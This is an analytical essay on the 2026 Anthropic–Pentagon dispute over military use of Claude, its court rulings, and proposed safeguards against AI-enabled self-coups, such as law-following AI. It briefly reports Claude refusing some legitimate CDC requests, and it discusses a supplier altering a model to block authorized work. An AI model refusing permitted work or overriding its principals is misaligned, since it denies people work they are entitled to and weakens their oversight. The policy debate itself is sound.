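In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought openly over who decides what a military may do with an AI model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

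Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that current AI lacks the judgment of trained troops and is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he wrote that the government may buy scattered records without a warrant, that AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. He also said the government was free to choose another supplier and offered to help with the handover.

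Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company in February that its concerns were understandable, but that many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that officials accountable to voters should set the terms of war, and that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations. A supplier with such a veto could obstruct a legitimate government as well as a usurper.

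On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The two courts that have since ruled applied different laws and reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she noted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the department considered authorized.

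In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

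A supplier can refuse to sign a contract, but once it has delivered a system, it may be unable to stop an operation that uses it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The government at first claimed that the company had a backdoor into deployed systems, then abandoned the claim.

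It can still shape the next version, which was the appeals court's concern. Built-in refusals can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

Removing a supplier can take a while. About a month after the ban, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing The Washington Post, reported that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. A ruler who learned shortly before a decisive step that his supplier would not cooperate might have no replacement ready, but he might not need one if the version he already had kept working.

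The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and neither side was arguing about a self-coup. But a ruler who closes a parliament will usually say his order is lawful, and a contract that permits all lawful uses does not settle who decides whether the order is lawful when it is given. Courts could rule on it afterwards, as they did in South Korea.

### Proposed safeguards

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes limiting how much autonomous force one person can command and requiring several people to authorize its use. Both measures would restore some of the need for human cooperation that automation removes. If no commander could control more than a tenth of the machines, a ruler who needed seven-tenths of them would again have to win over at least seven commanders.

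The main weakness of both is that a ruler may be able to choose those people. If three officials must all approve an operation and each independently has a 50 percent chance of agreeing, he gets approval 12.5 percent of the time. If he replaces them with people who are each 90 percent likely to agree, he gets it 73 percent of the time. The requirement would be more robust if a court or legislature appointed some of the three, though a military will object that outsiders could delay its response to an attack. Forethought also notes that only a Pentagon directive now governs American autonomous weapons, and that the government could rescind it at any time.

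Forethought also proposes that agencies log all their use of AI, that software alert courts or congressional committees to suspicious activity, and that whistleblowers in national security be able to speak to Congress. These measures target insiders who would misuse a system in secret. AI systems could be easier to audit than people because they create records automatically. But a log does not stop anything by itself. Much of this work is classified, government contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data, and a committee can do little if the alert arrives after soldiers or robots have closed its building. Logs would be more useful during the months of preparation, when they might show a transfer of access credentials.

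Buying from several independent suppliers would keep any one developer from becoming the new guardian. Forethought similarly suggests that a government-led AI project should guarantee access so that one company does not control everything. But a ruler can also use this diversity to get around a refusal, and Hegseth's remark about other suppliers shows how easily an official can threaten to do so. If each of five suppliers independently refused an improper request 80 percent of the time, a ruler who could ask all five would find a willing one 67 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a ruler with only one supplier.

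The result reverses if he needs every supplier to cooperate. If one company supplied the machines, another the communications and a third the computing, and each could stop the whole force, the chance that all three agreed would be less than 1 percent. Several suppliers therefore protect a parliament only when they do different jobs. A government that wants reliable weapons has good reason to prefer suppliers that can replace one another, because otherwise any one of them could disarm it in a war.

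Employees at AI developers could also restore some of the human ability to refuse. Forethought suggests that AI researchers form a coalition in which each member pledges not to support certain uses, modeled on the scientists who founded the Federation of American Scientists after the Manhattan Project. Employers would have to listen because the researchers' skills are scarce. This leverage might not last, because a company whose AI can do research needs fewer researchers and could dismiss the signatories first.

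Law-following AI is the proposal that most directly addresses the loss of people who can refuse orders. It would train government AI systems to obey the law and not only their instructions. Forethought wants to preserve the kind of refusal it credits to commanders in Seoul in 2024. The South Korean judges gave more of the credit to field commanders and soldiers. Machines would replace these people first, so the training would matter most in the machines that take over their work at the scene.

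Forethought acknowledges that basic questions are still open, including which laws a system should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them. Maduro's government had a Supreme Court ruling behind many of its moves against the National Assembly. A system that deferred to the court would have helped him, and one that overruled it would have been making constitutional law on its own. Requiring systems to follow the law would probably work best against a ruler like Wahid or Yoon, who gave his order before any court had approved it. Rulers who first took over the courts would be much harder to stop.

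Forethought also offers a narrower rule that would only require systems to refuse to help undermine the constitutional order. It would interfere less with ordinary military work, but someone would still have to define that order and check that the training had succeeded. A ruler could also try to have the rule removed, but he would need developers willing to do it and testers willing to stay quiet, and either group might warn the legislature while it was still sitting.
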